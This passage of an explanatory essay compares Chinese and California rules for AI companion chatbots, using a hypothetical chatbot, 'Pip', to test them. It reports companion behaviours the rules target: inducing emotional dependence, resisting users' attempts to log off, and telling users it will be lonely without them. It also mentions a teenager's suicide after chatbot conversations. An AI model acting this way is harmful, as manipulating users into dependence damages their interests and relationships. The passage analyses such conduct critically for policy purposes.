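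Article 8 prohibits providers from pandering to users to the point of causing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. It also prohibits psychological manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Article 10 prohibits providers from aiming to replace social contact. When a user seems to be growing too dependent, the provider must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI system. Providers must also remind all users about the time after every two hours of continuous use.

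Other articles protect choice. If someone asks to log off, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to hold them there. Users can copy and delete their chat records, and providers must, where possible, give notice before ending a service. The rules also encourage companionship for older people, so they don't treat all reliance on AI as bad.

Ordinary Pip would probably break the rule on logging off, and perhaps the rule against inducing dependence. Revised Pip would come closer to complying, but would need the two-hour reminders. The company would have to submit a safety assessment when it launched Pip or added features, even though it has far fewer than the million registered or 100,000 monthly users that would be enough to require one. The assessment covers hours of use but not whether people still have friends. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New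 Line* likewise notes that emotional dependence is not a separate category in the assessment.

The same rules restrict what a companion may say about politics and religion, and ban content that goes against "core socialist values". A housebound person who wants to discuss these subjects with Pip therefore loses some freedom of thought and expression, which is also on Nussbaum's list.

Just Security also reports that the two largest Chinese AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, closed their custom companion characters around the day the rules took effect, about ten days after announcing the closures. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. The rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, but they do not ban companion characters for adults. The companies seem to have removed the whole feature because they could not tell how much emotional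 interaction regulators would accept. Smaller apps kept running, so people who depended on a character may have moved to a less careful provider.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires much less of companies whose users are adults. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is not one. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

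The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, described the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". But the law has no general ban on manipulating adults and no rule that chatbots must be easy to leave. Ordinary Pip could tell every user that it will be lonely without them and still comply, although other laws might apply.

The state has since become much stricter about children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, which lawmakers named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the new law replaces the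 earlier law's duties towards minors. Operators' default settings must limit children to one hour of companion use at a time and two hours a day, and must turn off push notifications. They must also turn off lasting memory, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Only a parent or guardian can change these settings.

The new law can also affect adults. Operators must find out how old their users are or give everyone the protections for children. If Pip's company chose the second option, Pip would forget a housebound woman of 50 between conversations and stop talking to her after two hours a day, until the company knew she was an adult.

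| | Protects choice | Restricts dependence | Requires particular conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, adults | Prompt exit, control of chat records, notice of closure | Yes, bans inducing it and requires warnings | Time reminders, crisis help, limits on content |
| California, adults | Disclosure that the chatbot is not human | No | Suicide protocol, age checks |
| California, children | Parents can change the default settings | Yes, through limits on time and memory | Risk assessments, crisis protocol, regular notices |

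Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of China's rules with the laws of California and New York. According to Xin, American law lets users shape these relationships and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their social ties. This fairly describes how the two treat adults, though California now restricts children's use in some detail.

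Neither set of rules requires a company to check whether its users still have anyone to call. In California, Pip's company could keep the ordinary version for adults and leave about 370 people below the friendship threshold. In China, it could follow Doubao and Qwen and withdraw Pip with ten days' notice, and about 120 housebound people might lose the contact they had gained.
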